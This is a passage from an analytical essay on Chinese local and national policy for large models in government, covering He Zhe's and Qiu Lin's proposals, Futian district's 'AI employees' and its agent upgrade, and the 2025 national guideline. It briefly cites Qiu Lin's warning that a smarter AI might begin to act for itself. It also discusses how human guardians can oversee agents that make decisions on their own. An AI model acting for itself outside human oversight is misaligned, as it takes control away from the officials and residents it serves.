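Longgang had ten local models in this cluster by February 2025 and had launched 40 applications, including one that helps officials write documents and another that sends residents' requests to the right office. In December 2024, Shenzhen had also promised to spend up to 50 million yuan a year on opening areas such as public services to AI products. These supplies are shared within one city's government, whereas He Zhe's grid would be a much larger project, serving the whole of society with suppliers competing for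 users.

### A separate law for each new use

The commentary's third recommendation is that the state make laws on where people may use general-purpose AI and who or what may connect to it. He Zhe thinks it inevitable that people will connect to large models through brain interfaces and wearable devices, and expects them to accept humanoid robots that do the same. Connecting everything else is harder, because a robot dog or even a tree that could talk with people and was cleverer than they are would seriously challenge ordinary life and the way society is arranged. He Zhe wants lawmakers to consider each such case separately and cautiously.

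Suppose a city parks office connects an old tree to a large model so that visitors can ask it questions. Someone has to decide whether the tree may record children's voices and who is liable if it tells a visitor that a poisonous berry is safe. If lawmakers consider the tree on its own, they can look at the actual device and its users. But they may still be debating it when the next park installs a talking statue, which a law about trees would not cover.

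Kang and Wang's proposal to sort uses of AI by risk handles this better, because a new device falls into an existing category from its first day. The two approaches can work together, with general categories as the default and special laws for cases the categories handle badly. He Zhe does not say what rules should apply to a case before a special law is passed, which is probably the most important gap in the recommendation.

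The Carnegie Endowment reports a promise of new AI laws, which shows that the leadership already favoured He Zhe's recommendation in general terms. He Zhe adds a view about method. The recommendation also concerns a different part of government from the one that handles permits and benefits. It gives the state more legislative work and leaves open which institution would do it.

### Qiu Lin's small government

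Qiu Lin expects the same technology to remake the offices themselves. Everyone's phone would connect to a personal model that held the user's information, and each department's model would deal directly with those personal models. The noodle shop owner's model would send the bureau the information it needed, which the bureau's model would check, so he would not have to fill in a form.

Such a government would need only a few officials. Some would sit on ethics committees that wrote rules for the AI and checked its decisions in new situations. Others would step in when the AI could not decide. AI would lead the tax department and monitor the budget as money was spent. The government would resemble a "technology platform" that provided infrastructure and rules, while AI carried out most of society's business without a complicated bureaucracy. Qiu Lin also warns that an AI smarter than people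 might begin to act for itself.

Of the two contributions, only this one describes a full government transformation, but the evidence for it is thin. One of Qiu Lin's examples is that Elon Musk's team in the United States found 300-year-old people still drawing welfare. An impossible age is a sign of a bad record, but it does not by itself show that anyone received money. An AI that relied on the record would repeat the mistake, as the welfare system did with the flat that the cleaner had already sold.

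The plan to bring in a human when the AI cannot decide also has a flaw, because officials would not see the cases that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. The system that refused the cleaner reached a decision without difficulty, so nothing would have sent her claim to a person. The audits that Qiu Lin proposes in an English article in China Daily would help, provided the auditors also sampled the easy cases.

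Qiu Lin warns that the loss of many civil service posts would leave people doubting their own worth, and that the state would have to spend heavily on counselling and support for five to ten years. The money saved on staff would go to education, health care and welfare. Qiu Lin estimates neither the savings nor the spending on support, so it is impossible to tell how much would be left for these services.

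### What Shenzhen's "AI civil servants" do

Qiu Lin's main practical example is a report that Shenzhen had introduced 70 "AI civil servants" and that they did two days' work in two minutes. The number 70 is correct, but the systems belong to one district, Futian. Ma (2025), in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*, reports that Futian's 70 "digital employees" cover 11 major tasks and 240 situations in government work.

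According to *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (Global Times, 2025), the district built its "AI employees" on the full-size R1 model. The name is misleading, because they are best understood as 70 applications of one model, each set up for particular jobs such as correcting the format of documents. They are not equivalent to 70 officials, since one application might save a few minutes a day for a thousand people and another might do most of one person's job.

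The published figures show smaller time savings than Qiu Lin's. People's Daily's *AI technology boosts efficiency of government services in China* (2025) reports cuts in processing time of up to 90 per cent, which would reduce two eight-hour working days to 96 minutes. Reducing them to two minutes would take a cut of 99.8 per cent. A single task may have gone that fast, but it is not a fair measure of the whole programme, and even the 90 per cent figure is a maximum rather than an average.

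The two newspapers also differ on what the accuracy figure measures. People's Daily reports precision above 95 per cent in processing documents, while Global Times gives the same figure for the narrower task of correcting their format. Formatting documents accurately is useful to an office that produces many of them, but it doesn't show that the system could judge a kitchen plan or a welfare claim, where an error rate of one in 20 would be alarming.

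Futian district's government services and data bureau says the department using each digital employee appoints a guardian (监护人), who directs its work and answers for it if something goes wrong. The district also issued its own rules for AI in government work, which it presented as the first of their kind in China.

Chen Lijun and Zhang Shimin (2026), in 新一代人工智能技术与公共人力资源管理 ("New-generation AI and public human resource management"), expect AI to improve decisions and predictions in public work, as well as some staff members' motivation and performance. They also expect it to blur responsibility and to provoke aversion in some of the staff who have to work with it. Naming a guardian addresses the blurred responsibility, at least on paper. Whether that is fair to the guardian depends on how much of the system's work one person can check.

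Checking became harder in March 2026, when Futian released a second version. Wei (2026), in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*, describes a change from an assistant that answers questions to an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. The new version breaks a task into parts, schedules them, makes decisions on its own and corrects its errors. The district intends it to reduce the workload at community service centres. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that it is built around a local adaptation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had just become popular across China.

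A guardian can read a draft letter before it goes out, but an agent may open several databases, compare records and update a file before anyone looks. The guardian then needs a log of those steps and time to read it. So the move to agents may create a new kind of post, even if it removes some old ones. That supports He Zhe's thesis more than the first version did, because a government cannot meet this need just by installing better software. It does not support Qiu Lin's forecast of far fewer staff until someone compares the number of posts Futian has cut with the number of guardians it has appointed.

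### The October 2025 guideline

National policy on large models in government is more cautious than Qiu Lin and more specific than He Zhe. Lin Yuchen reports that the guideline from the Cyberspace Administration of China allows for AI in four areas:

- **Government services:** answering questions, filling in forms and guiding applicants.
- **Social governance:** monitoring infrastructure, predicting risks and helping with law enforcement.
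- **Office work:** drafting documents, finding information and distributing tasks, partly to relieve staff at the lowest levels.
- **Support for decisions:** predicting disasters, simulating emergencies and evaluating policies.

The guideline is closest to He Zhe's views on infrastructure. Under it, governments at all levels should avoid "fragmented" construction and share computing through "East Data, West Computing", a national project. It also encourages provinces to set up unified platforms so that one department can reuse another's models, and it promotes national standards. But He Zhe expects a shared network to grow out of competition between companies, whereas under the guideline the state organises the sharing, at least for its own offices.

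That difference matters because of Peng's objection that departments protect their own interests. A department with its own model has little reason to give it up for a common one, however good. An instruction from above may overcome this reluctance, as it did in Guangdong, but encouragement alone may achieve much less.

The agreement is not evidence that He Zhe influenced the guideline. Shenzhen had put R1 on a shared cloud by February 2025, and Longgang had its common base of models by then. Anyone who saw several departments separately buying similar systems could have reached the same conclusion.

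The guideline sets requirements for data quality and content that He Zhe's closing recommendations leave out. Governments must train their models on accurate data whose origin they can trace, keep security logs and protect state secrets. They must audit what the models produce, make algorithms transparent and warn users on screen that answers may mislead. Supervision runs from a model's training to its retirement, and departments must keep updating their models in response to users. Traceable data might have helped the cleaner, but an audit of the model's wording would have passed the refusal she received, because it was clear and matched the record.

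The sharpest disagreement is with Qiu Lin. Under the guideline, AI must stay an "auxiliary" tool and must not become the decision-maker, whereas Qiu Lin would let AI decide and call in people when it fails. The guideline also provides for training officials to understand AI better, which implies that officials will remain.

Futian's second version seems to conflict with this rule, since Wei lists "autonomous decision-making" among its abilities only five months later. The phrase is compatible with the rule if it means that the agent chooses which record to open next, but not if it means that the agent decides a resident's request. In practice, the agent follows the rule if an official has to approve the result before it affects anyone.

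### How the 2025 position differs from the 2016 one

He Zhe still believes that technology leaves institutions little choice. He Zhe wrote in 2016 that AI required government to transform, and in 2025 that a common AI network is almost inevitable. Both times the argument goes from what a technology can do to what institutions will have to do, and it gives too little attention to people who might prefer things as they are.

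He Zhe's 2016 thesis was about offices and the people in them, while the 2025 recommendations are about a network that serves the whole of society and laws for the devices that join it. The state therefore appears in the recommendations mainly as a maker of standards and rules. He Zhe had already asked in 2018 whether AI would lead to a new despotism, but the caution in 2025 is more practical and includes a proposal for how to legislate.

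The closing recommendations do not mention ranks, departments or civil servants. This omission does not show that He Zhe has dropped the claim that AI will change them, because the piece is a short response to DeepSeek and the grant behind it covers a subject close to that of the 2016 article. But a government could follow his recommendations and keep all its present posts. Qiu Lin, rather than He Zhe, argues for a smaller civil service in the DeepSeek feature.
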